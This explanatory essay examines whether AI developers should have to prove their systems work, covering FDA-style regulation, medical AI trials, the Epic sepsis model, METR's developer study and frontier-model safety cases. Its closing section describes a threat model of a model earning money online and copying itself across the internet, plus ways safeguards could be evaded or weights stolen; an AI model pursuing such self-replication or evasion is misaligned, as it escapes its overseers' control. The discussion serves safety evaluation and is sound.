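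AI companies already do a good deal of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The AI Now Institute objects that in red teaming each company chooses its own measures and looks only for risks. Red teaming therefore doesn't show that a system works, since a chatbot that resists every attack may still give useless advice.

The AI Now Institute also expects a burden of proof to create knowledge that would not otherwise exist. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to research them to get approval. The institute describes efficacy testing as a possible "existential challenge" to AI businesses where nobody yet has a method of confirming the supposed benefits.

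The institute has several reservations about copying the FDA. By one 2022 estimate, the companies that the FDA regulates pay for 65 percent of its work through fees, and the agency reports to them on how it spends the money. An AI regulator might depend even more on the companies it regulates, since it would probably have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all sell AI products that it would have to judge. It would also be hard to define which companies are in the AI market, since a definition that covers developing AI for internal use would include Walmart.

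The report ends with the question of whether the United States needs an FDA for AI. Many of the experts the institute consulted answered "No, at least not in that exact form". The institute takes no position on creating a new agency. It recommends applying particular FDA practices where they fit, above all to finished products with a known use.

### The argument in steps

Neither work sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but together they support this one:

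1. Many AI systems in use fail at the task for which people bought them.
2. These failures hurt people who did not choose the system.
3. A benefit is the only thing that can justify exposing people to a risk.
4. The developer is in the best position to produce evidence of the benefit.
5. Therefore the developer should have to show that the system works before releasing it.

Requiring developers to show that a system works before they release it needs further justification, because a government could instead wait for failures and punish them. The AI Now Institute replies that the United States already does roughly this with AI. Regulators usually step in after a journalist, researcher or whistleblower has exposed a problem, often too late to put it right. In Michigan, a computer system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, including Brian Russell. The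 state cleared him two years later, but by then he had filed for bankruptcy.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

The cases that Raji and colleagues collected all date from before ChatGPT. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than anything on sale then. They can write working software and carry out long tasks without help, so critics can no longer assume that an AI system does not work. Some of the paper has aged badly as a result. It called the fear that people might lose control of a very intelligent system "extremely premature" and treated much of the concern about misuse as hype. By July 2026, worries about hacking had twice pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation, first of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

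However, better models do not remove every kind of failure. A photograph of a face still contains no information about whether someone is a criminal. Salespeople can exaggerate a good model's abilities as easily as a bad one's. Many of the systems that public agencies call intelligent are simple formulas written by hand, so advances in AI models do not improve them.

High test scores are also weak evidence that an AI system will be useful in practice. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that performance tests before deployment often do not reliably predict real-world performance. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan partly explain why test results and real-world benefits differ in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Before a new ability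 does any economic good, somebody has to build a product around it, and organizations have to change how they work. An attacker can skip most of this. A high score may therefore be better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is useful.

*AI Comes for Nursing*, a study that the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage for November 2026, argues that hospitals are adding AI tools quickly, often without telling nurses what has changed. It also argues that little independent evidence shows the tools work as advertised. Raji and colleagues had already cited a sepsis-prediction model that hundreds of hospitals used before outside researchers found it unreliable.

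In 2026 it is easier to defend a weaker version of the first premise, that nobody has shown whether many of the AI systems in use work. Missing evidence does not prove that these systems fail, just as the academy's review of old drugs did not prove that 70 percent of the claims made for those drugs were false. The argument still holds with the weaker premise, because a burden of proof is meant to produce the missing evidence.

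### Whether buyers can judge for themselves

A company that buys a bad programming assistant will soon notice and cancel the subscription. Business customers can also investigate before they buy. The law firm Reed Smith, in *AI validity frameworks*, advises them to ask suppliers for relevant test results and to try several products on their own data. If buyers can do this, a government may not need to demand proof for them.

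Some buyers cannot judge whether an AI system works. Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* covers software that predicts who will commit a crime, succeed in a job or do well at university. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new work, says the book documents sellers who push overhyped products on purchasing staff with no technical training at underfunded institutions. Even a rich and expert buyer can take years to find out whether a system works. MD Anderson, a leading cancer hospital, spent $62 million on IBM's Watson system before cancelling the project with no results.

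A larger problem is that the buyer may be satisfied with a system that harms other people. An Indiana governor kept an automated welfare system running under a $1.4 billion contract even though it led to 54 percent more denied applications. A government that wants to spend less on welfare might call that a success. A test of whether the software saved money would not count eligible families' lost payments against it.

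The case for requiring developers to show that their systems work is stronger for some products than for others. It is weaker when someone asks a chatbot to improve a cover letter, much as it is for a harmless cold remedy, because the buyer is also the person affected and can see whether the letter has improved. It is stronger when the user cannot tell good output from bad, as with medical advice, and strongest when an institution uses a system on people who cannot refuse.

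### Whether risk always needs a proven benefit

Most products go on sale without proof of benefit. Nobody runs trials to show that kitchen knives are beneficial, for example, although knives injure people every day. The third premise seems to require such trials, and few people would want to live under that rule.

The premise is more plausible if it covers only risks that people have not accepted for themselves. A cook can see whether a knife cuts and chooses to use it. A student accused of cheating because of voice-recognition software had not seen whether the software worked or chosen to be subject to it, so it seems fair to ask the people who built and used it to show that it could tell cheats from honest candidates.

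Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a more general test, under which a rule needs stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens someone not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They are criticizing proposals to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, which often do all three. A rule requiring fraud-detection software to detect fraud does much better. The harm has already happened in Michigan, the developer is directly responsible for whether the software works, and a legislature could pass the rule in the ordinary way.

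### General-purpose models have no single use to test

A drug company tests its product for an indication, the disease or condition the drug treats, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that such models have an infinite number of perfectly safe uses, such as reading scans, translating medical records and detecting fraud, along with some dangerous ones. A company could not run a separate trial for every use.

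The AI Now Institute largely accepts this, saying that a general-purpose system is hard to evaluate for safety and efficacy because nobody knows all the ways it will be used. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that the product a regulator would be approving is hard to define. The same model might answer questions in a chatbot and summarize records in a hospital, and its developer might update it every few weeks.

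The objection also counts against the fourth premise. A company such as OpenAI knows best how it built a model, but a hospital knows more about its own patients and staff, so neither can produce all the evidence alone.

The most practical reply is to place the burden on whoever sells the model for a particular use. A company that sells it as a tool for finding tumours on chest X-rays has named a use and a benefit, and can specify which patients the tool is for. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that contain generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale. In its proposed framework, the agency considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach in principle.

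*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an interest in this position because it moves responsibility away from doctors. Their position also leaves open which company counts as the maker. Many vendors build on another company's model, and Digital Health Insights lists the responsibility of these vendors among the questions the FDA has put to the public. At a minimum, the AI Now Institute demands that developers of base models document them clearly, including the training data, so that the companies building on them can run proper tests.

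Regulators could also treat a model more like a doctor than a drug. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that the FDA's approval system for devices misses many of the generative AI tools that clinicians use. Like a generative model, a doctor has no single intended use. Examiners test doctors on a sample of the tasks they may face, and then let them practise under supervision. But these exams rely on people having roughly similar strengths. A student who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly count the patient's tablets, but a model that makes the same diagnosis may miscount them.

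A regulator could also start from the developer's own claims. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes asking what a company claims about its system, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. A company that says its model can do a lawyer's work, but has tested it only on multiple-choice exam questions, lacks evidence connecting the test to the claim. However, a developer could escape the burden by claiming very little. Drug law avoids this problem because a company must propose a use for a new drug to get it approved.

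All three replies leave open how a regulator should judge the base model. A hospital trial may show that a model helps radiologists, but the same model might also help someone make a weapon, and that risk comes from the base model rather than the hospital's product. To decide whether to allow the base model, a regulator would have to compare the risk with the combined benefit of all its uses, which no trial can measure in advance. The AI Now Institute's argument about trade-offs is therefore weakest for frontier models, where the possible harms are largest. For regulation at this level, the institute itself suggests drawing on other approaches, such as the way financial regulators treat risks to the whole banking system.

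### Whether trials cost too much time and favour large firms

Drug trials take years, but an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months before a better one replaces it, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. A model could therefore be obsolete before a long trial ended. Delaying a model might also do more harm than delaying a drug, because people would go without all of its uses at once.

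Medical AI suggests how much a burden of proof may limit the products available. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article, cites a review that found 97 percent of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8 percent in the United States. Another review found that the FDA had authorized just one of the 26 AI devices sold in Europe and Britain for examining tissue samples. One program for reading chest X-rays can report 124 kinds of finding abroad but only five in the United States.

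These figures count products on sale and do not measure whether patients in Europe are better off. Some of the devices missing from the American market may not work, and Americans have lost nothing by waiting for those. Trial requirements probably do not explain most of the gap, because the developers of nearly all FDA-cleared AI devices got them to market by showing that they resembled older devices.

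Proving efficacy also need not take as long as a drug trial. The Educational Testing Service could have measured its software's error rate on recordings of known speakers before anyone lost a visa. Raji and colleagues say they are asking about basic functions and do not expect a model to handle every unusual case. The AI Now Institute thinks a regulator could adjust the rigour of the test to the setting, as the FDA does when it agrees with a company on what a trial will measure. The burden would still be heavy for systems whose benefits take years to appear, such as software marketed as improving children's education.

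The objection about competition is harder to answer. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a start-up can. It notes that economists were less surprised than others when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023.

Supporters of regulation make similar criticisms of drug regulation. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. Javorsky writes that the expense prices many small and medium-sized companies out of drug development. She also writes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. That decline began before Congress required proof of efficacy and must have several causes, but she considers regulators' growing fear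 of risk an important one.

A regulator could exempt low-stakes products, or pay for test data that every company can use. Some small firms might gain, because they could use a trial result to prove that their product beats a famous rival's. Large companies would probably still keep an advantage, and anyone who supports the burden has to accept some loss of competition.

### Where the critics disagree about approval

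Not everyone who doubts that AI systems are reliable wants a government to approve the systems before release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, comes closest to that position. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* (July 2026), he repeats his call for "preflight testing" of models that companies deploy on a large scale. He would like the testing to be mandatory, transparent and independent, perhaps modeled on the FDA's cost-benefit analysis.

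Marcus was welcoming a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for companies to share frontier models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes tests for dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities, but mentions no test of whether a model is useful. Although Marcus calls the proposed approach excellent, its tests would therefore assess the risks needed for an FDA-style analysis but not the benefits.

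Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wants developers to meet the standards that engineers already use for dangerous equipment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which she wrote with Myers West, criticizes AI laboratories for arguing that their models are safe without first stating how much risk is acceptable. Engineers who design an emergency shutdown system for a chemical plant must meet a target for how often it may fail when needed, which at the strictest of the four usual levels is less than once in 10,000 times. Khlaaf and Myers West want similar figures for AI, based on how much risk society will tolerate in a particular use.

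Khlaaf also demands evidence for claims that AI is dangerously powerful. She called Anthropic's 2026 announcement of Mythos "a marketing post", in comments reproduced by the AI Now Institute, and said the company should be more open so that others could check its claims. She told CNN in September that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Her doubts about Mythos look weaker now that officials have taken its hacking abilities seriously enough to intervene. But her request for evidence still stands, and a company that had to document what its model can do would have to provide that evidence for both useful and dangerous abilities.

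Kapoor and Narayanan oppose approval for frontier models, although they have done as much as anyone to expose AI products that do not work. In their 2026 essay, they argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever stricter controls, such as licences and limits on models that anyone can download. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. For cybersecurity, this includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. They still support transparency and audit requirements, and accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

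The Cato Institute also objects that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. It considers this danger especially great for AI because people use AI to create speech. Kapoor and Narayanan have a related worry, and cite the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk as an example of the control officials already exercise.

Much of this disagreement is about frontier models and misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections have little force against a requirement that software for screening tenants or detecting welfare fraud work, because such software has a known use and nobody needs to keep it scarce. Marcus and Khlaaf would probably accept that requirement too. The industry's leaders have shown less interest in it. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all want outsiders to examine frontier models before release, Axios reports,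 but the tests Altman and Hassabis have described are meant to find dangers.

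## What trials of AI systems have shown, and how seldom they are required

Researchers can test an AI system much as they test a drug, by using it on some people chosen at random and comparing them with the rest. In the largest trial of this kind in cancer screening, radiologists in Sweden used AI to help read the mammograms of about 53,000 women and read those of another 53,000 without it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

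Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, but they still miss some cancers. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. They are often aggressive or advanced, and radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20 to 30 percent of them on the earlier mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

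*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned women at four sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, AI software first rated the risk that each mammogram showed cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

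| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The primary outcome, which decided whether the trial succeeded, was the rate of interval cancers. The team had designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. AI support would pass if the researchers could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher than under standard reading. The rate was 12 percent lower, and AI support passed because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, within the 20 percent limit.

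The same confidence interval includes no difference, so the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. The Lancet nevertheless announced in a press release, which ecancer reprinted, that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The release also listed falls in invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, but the paper presents these counts only as descriptions.

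The evidence on detection is stronger. Radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers at screening, a statistically significant increase, and did 44 percent less reading, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

However, they found 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that standard reading would have caught at a later screening or that would never have made anyone ill. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind, called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. The extra cancers also inflate the AI group's 80.5 percent, because that figure includes a harmless cancer only if somebody finds it.

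An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the additional cancers found with AI support were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The next round of screening should provide better evidence, because if AI support helped radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, they should then find fewer of them in the AI-supported group.

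The trial therefore proves only that, in a Swedish screening programme staffed by experienced radiologists, this software can save almost half the reading work and find more cancers without a large rise in the number that screening misses. The team did not measure deaths or test AI without radiologists, and it tested only one AI system with one type of mammography machine.

In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, and the AI and remaining radiologist together found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8 percent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect across these two trials and MASAI, but advises against using it because the three trials addressed different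 questions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals started using a well-known program for predicting sepsis before they learned how well it worked. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that gave each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and warned staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

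*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, even though it raised an alarm in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight patients who set off an alarm had sepsis. The model caught just 183 cases of sepsis in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

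Epic had reported much better results. Its information sheet gave an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had relied on billing codes and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which doesn't help that doctor. The Michigan researchers excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

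Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that the company's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic's figures were accurate but measured something that mattered little to hospitals, which is a problem for any rule that lets developers choose how to test their own products.

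In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at all four. False alarms were still common. When the researchers set it to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

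By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and nobody had yet published an independent test of it across several health systems. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version. The four-system study was not designed to test whether the second version saves lives.

### Accurate software and healthier patients

Diagnostic accuracy is how well a program's output matches the truth, whereas patient benefit means that people live longer or feel better because doctors used the program. For an accurate sepsis warning to save a life, a nurse has to notice it among the false alarms, the doctor must not already know about the sepsis, and the patient must get treatment sooner and respond to it. Accuracy is therefore a surrogate for benefit, just as the count of bacteria on washed hands is a surrogate for preventing infections.

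In the early 2000s Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, encouraged the use of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later study found doctors read mammograms no better with the software, and in some ways worse, because of how they used it. The software in the Swedish trial also marks suspicious areas, but radiologists did better with it. Testing either program on stored images could not have shown how radiologists would react to it.

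Gerke and colleagues also discuss a patient monitor that learns to warn of a crisis 15 minutes earlier, with no more false alarms than before. Despite this apparent improvement, staff might begin to ignore the alarms because patients would still seem fine when they sound. The paper argues that regulators should evaluate the software together with the people and routines around it. It accepts that regulators cannot yet do this fully, and suggests smaller steps, such as trials in the settings where hospitals plan to use the product.

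The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is a more direct measure of patient benefit than accuracy on stored images, because these cancers are often more dangerous. Still, a drop in that rate would not by itself prove that fewer women die.

### How medical AI reaches the US market without a trial

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device has "substantial equivalence" to one already on sale, known as the predicate, but usually does not have to show that patients do better. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, and novel devices without a predicate can use the De Novo route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 devices had come through 510(k) and that only six had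 a reported randomized trial.

Clearing a device for its similarity to an older one is reasonable for a thermometer that gives the same readings, but it is riskier for AI, because two programs with the same average accuracy can fail on different patients. The older device, or predicate, may itself have been cleared this way, so a chain of clearances can lead back to a device with little evidence behind it. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8 percent of such devices reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to a predicate. Most of the others reported analyses of existing patient data.

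Some software does not need even this review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, programs that advise doctors may fall outside the legal definition of a device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They searched the agency's summaries for links to a public register of clinical trials and the medical literature for publications. Of 1,357 devices, they could link only 34 (2.5 percent) to registered prospective trials, and 12 had published results in a peer-reviewed journal. Three had a trial whose main outcome was a direct benefit to patients, such as fewer deaths or serious illnesses.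 Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or some other surrogate, and only nine had more than 500 participants. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but three of the trials.

These counts are probably too low, because the researchers could not open every FDA summary and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They appear to have missed even the Swedish mammography trial, since they list no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, that trial used Transpara, which the FDA has authorized. The survey also does not compare AI devices with ordinary medical devices, so it cannot show that AI devices are worse tested. But even if the true number of trials were five times higher, seven out of eight devices would have none.

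Companies have little reason to run trials that nobody requires. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value a start-up largely by whether it has won clearance, and that insurers cover cleared devices with or without evidence that patients benefit. A company that pays for a trial risks a bad result, while its rivals sell similar products without running one.

Under the survey's proposal, a product would need tests on varied past data before clearance, a study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards that measures benefit to patients. These minimums would be far too small for some products. At the rate in the Swedish control group, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers in total, too few to compare two ways of reading mammograms. The right sample size depends on how often the outcome occurs, so a regulator would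 have to set it for each product, as the FDA does with drugs.

### The FDA's pilot programme

In 2026 the FDA began a pilot, called TEMPO, in which it asks for less evidence before sale and more afterwards. The pilot covers digital health devices generally, including some that use generative AI. The agency agrees not to enforce certain rules, such as the requirement for authorization before sale, while providers use the device under a new Medicare payment scheme for chronic conditions. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for these uses.

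To join the pilot, a company must offer a device that poses no potential for serious risk and must support a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. This standard is much weaker than the substantial evidence required for a drug. The company then collects data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects it to apply for ordinary marketing authorization later. Companies may also ask the agency not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethical review. The FDA plans to take up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, including diabetes and depression.

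The glucose-monitoring company Dexcom was announced in July as the first participant in the FDA pilot. MedTech Dive reported that the first four participants the FDA picked included Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to people with anxiety or depression. The sessions last 20 minutes and a clinician oversees them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

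Under the payment scheme, Medicare rewards measurable improvement in patients' health, so providers have a reason to care whether the device works. But the pilot may not produce good evidence. The FDA suggests that applicants submit performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list does not mention a comparison group. Depression and anxiety often ease without treatment, so it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement in Limbic's patients came from the AI.

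The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI devices warned that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual method of testing a representative sample, as RAPS (2026) reported. A randomized trial avoids part of this problem, because researchers can give half the patients access to an AI therapist and measure how both groups feel after three months, without listing everything a patient might say to it. They could still miss rare, dangerous answers, because a trial of a few hundred people might not contain any.

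### Testing a general-purpose model for one use

A general-purpose model has many uses, but researchers can run a trial of just one. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial of AI for programming. It recruited 16 software developers to work on open-source projects they already knew. Fortune reports that they had an average of five years' experience. The developers chose 246 real tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

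Developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster, a gap of 39 percentage points, as Dubach (2026) notes. The result weakens the argument that customers can judge a programming assistant for themselves, because these developers were experts using the product on their own work and were, on average, wrong about whether it was helping.

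The trial's result applies to experienced developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. A beginner working on unfamiliar code might have saved time with the same tools. Models have since improved so much that the 19 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest.

METR tried to update its earlier result with a larger trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers were 18 percent faster with AI, and the new ones were 4 percent faster. Some people cited the 18 percent figure as proof that AI now speeds up programming. As Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*, METR had not made that claim; it considered its data too unreliable.

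The trial broke down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If those who gain most from AI refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks it helps with most, the remaining tasks will make AI look less useful than it is. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. It could no longer reliably measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

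In May 2026 METR published a survey in which people estimated how AI affected their own work. METR warned readers to be sceptical of the answers, because developers in the first trial had badly misjudged that effect.

### Cost, speed and feasibility

Accuracy tests can be quick and fairly cheap. The Michigan team needed about ten months of records that the hospital already had, and one of the four health systems in the later sepsis study supplied records of 54,420 patient visits from two months. Epic could have commissioned similar tests at a few hospitals before it sold the first version widely. Trials with people need not be expensive either. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, paying the developers in METR's trial would have cost about $74,000, plus the cost of staff and analysis, compared with tens of millions of dollars or more for a pivotal drug trial.

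Trials that measure benefit to patients are slower. The full results of the Swedish trial came almost five years after the first woman joined. A cancer charity, a confederation of cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for it, whereas under an American-style burden of proof the software's maker would have to pay.

A regulator could reduce the delay by asking for evidence in stages. In 2023 the Swedish team published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that AI support detected fewer cancers, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. A regulator could allow sales on evidence like this and require the interval-cancer results later, much as the FDA does with accelerated approval for drugs. It would also have to decide which updates need a new trial. For small changes, repeating the accuracy tests might be enough, though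 the example of the earlier alarm suggests that some small changes affect how people respond.

Delay can also make a good trial impossible. METR struggled to find developers who would work without AI once they had grown used to it. The researchers who tested Epic's second sepsis model wanted to run both versions without alerting staff, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The Swedish team avoided this problem in 2021 because reading by two radiologists was still normal practice, so women in the control group received the usual care.

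## How developers argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe

Developers of frontier models have mostly defended releases by arguing that the model could not cause a catastrophe, rather than by showing that it benefits people. Many have relied on the inability argument, that a model is acceptably safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even with every safeguard removed.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. At the time, researchers were calling on developers to provide evidence of safety, and a bill in California asked for a "positive safety determination", but nobody had explained in detail what the evidence should be. The paper proposed that developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting.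 Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation already do this. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise.

### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. To argue that a model is unable to cause one, a developer has to defend six premises:

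1. Testers have identified the strategies that people, or the model itself, could use to cause a catastrophe.
2. The testers have designed proxy tasks, which are safe to test and stand in for the harmful ones. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model is able to do.
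5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns from experience or people modify it.
6. The testers are nearly as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies.

Clymer and colleagues consider the danger that a model could gain power by earning money online and copying itself across the internet. Their proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. A model that cannot do this is unlikely to support itself online.

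The developer fine-tunes the model because a poor score doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability. A model may fail a task with one prompt and succeed with a better one. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers do the tasks themselves and train the model on records of how they did them. They consider failure after this training stronger evidence of inability than failure after reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reward, so the model may keep failing at a task it could have learned from examples.

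Testers will always miss some strategies and some ways of improving a model. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by testing whether the model also fails at much easier versions of a dangerous task.

### Why this argument came first

The inability argument does not depend on safeguards working or on the model behaving well. A model that cannot help build a weapon cannot do so even if someone steals it, a user tricks it, or it acts on its own initiative.

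Clymer and colleagues expect developers of more capable models to turn to three other arguments, all of which require more trust. A developer could argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm. It would have to show that nobody can get around the safeguards, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run it without safeguards. A developer could instead argue that the model is trustworthy and would not cause harm even if it could. It would have to show that the model behaves well in situations testers never tried. Eventually, people might have to rely on trusted AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe.

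*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls inability the "simplest and best understood" argument. It adds that developers were already relying on this argument, often without saying so, whenever they published tests of dangerous capabilities as evidence of safety.

This argument stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues estimate that AI systems able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copying themselves. Developers want to sell models with many of the same skills, and they can no longer make the argument for some dangers.

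### From the top claim to the evidence

The template by Goemans and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI), applies the inability argument to hacking. The developer starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody could test this directly, so the developer divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The template also lists ways in which the claims could fail.

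| Step | What the developer claims | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Known kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk, and the developer will notice and respond to new kinds | New attacks do harm before anyone responds, or the company is unwilling to withdraw a profitable model |
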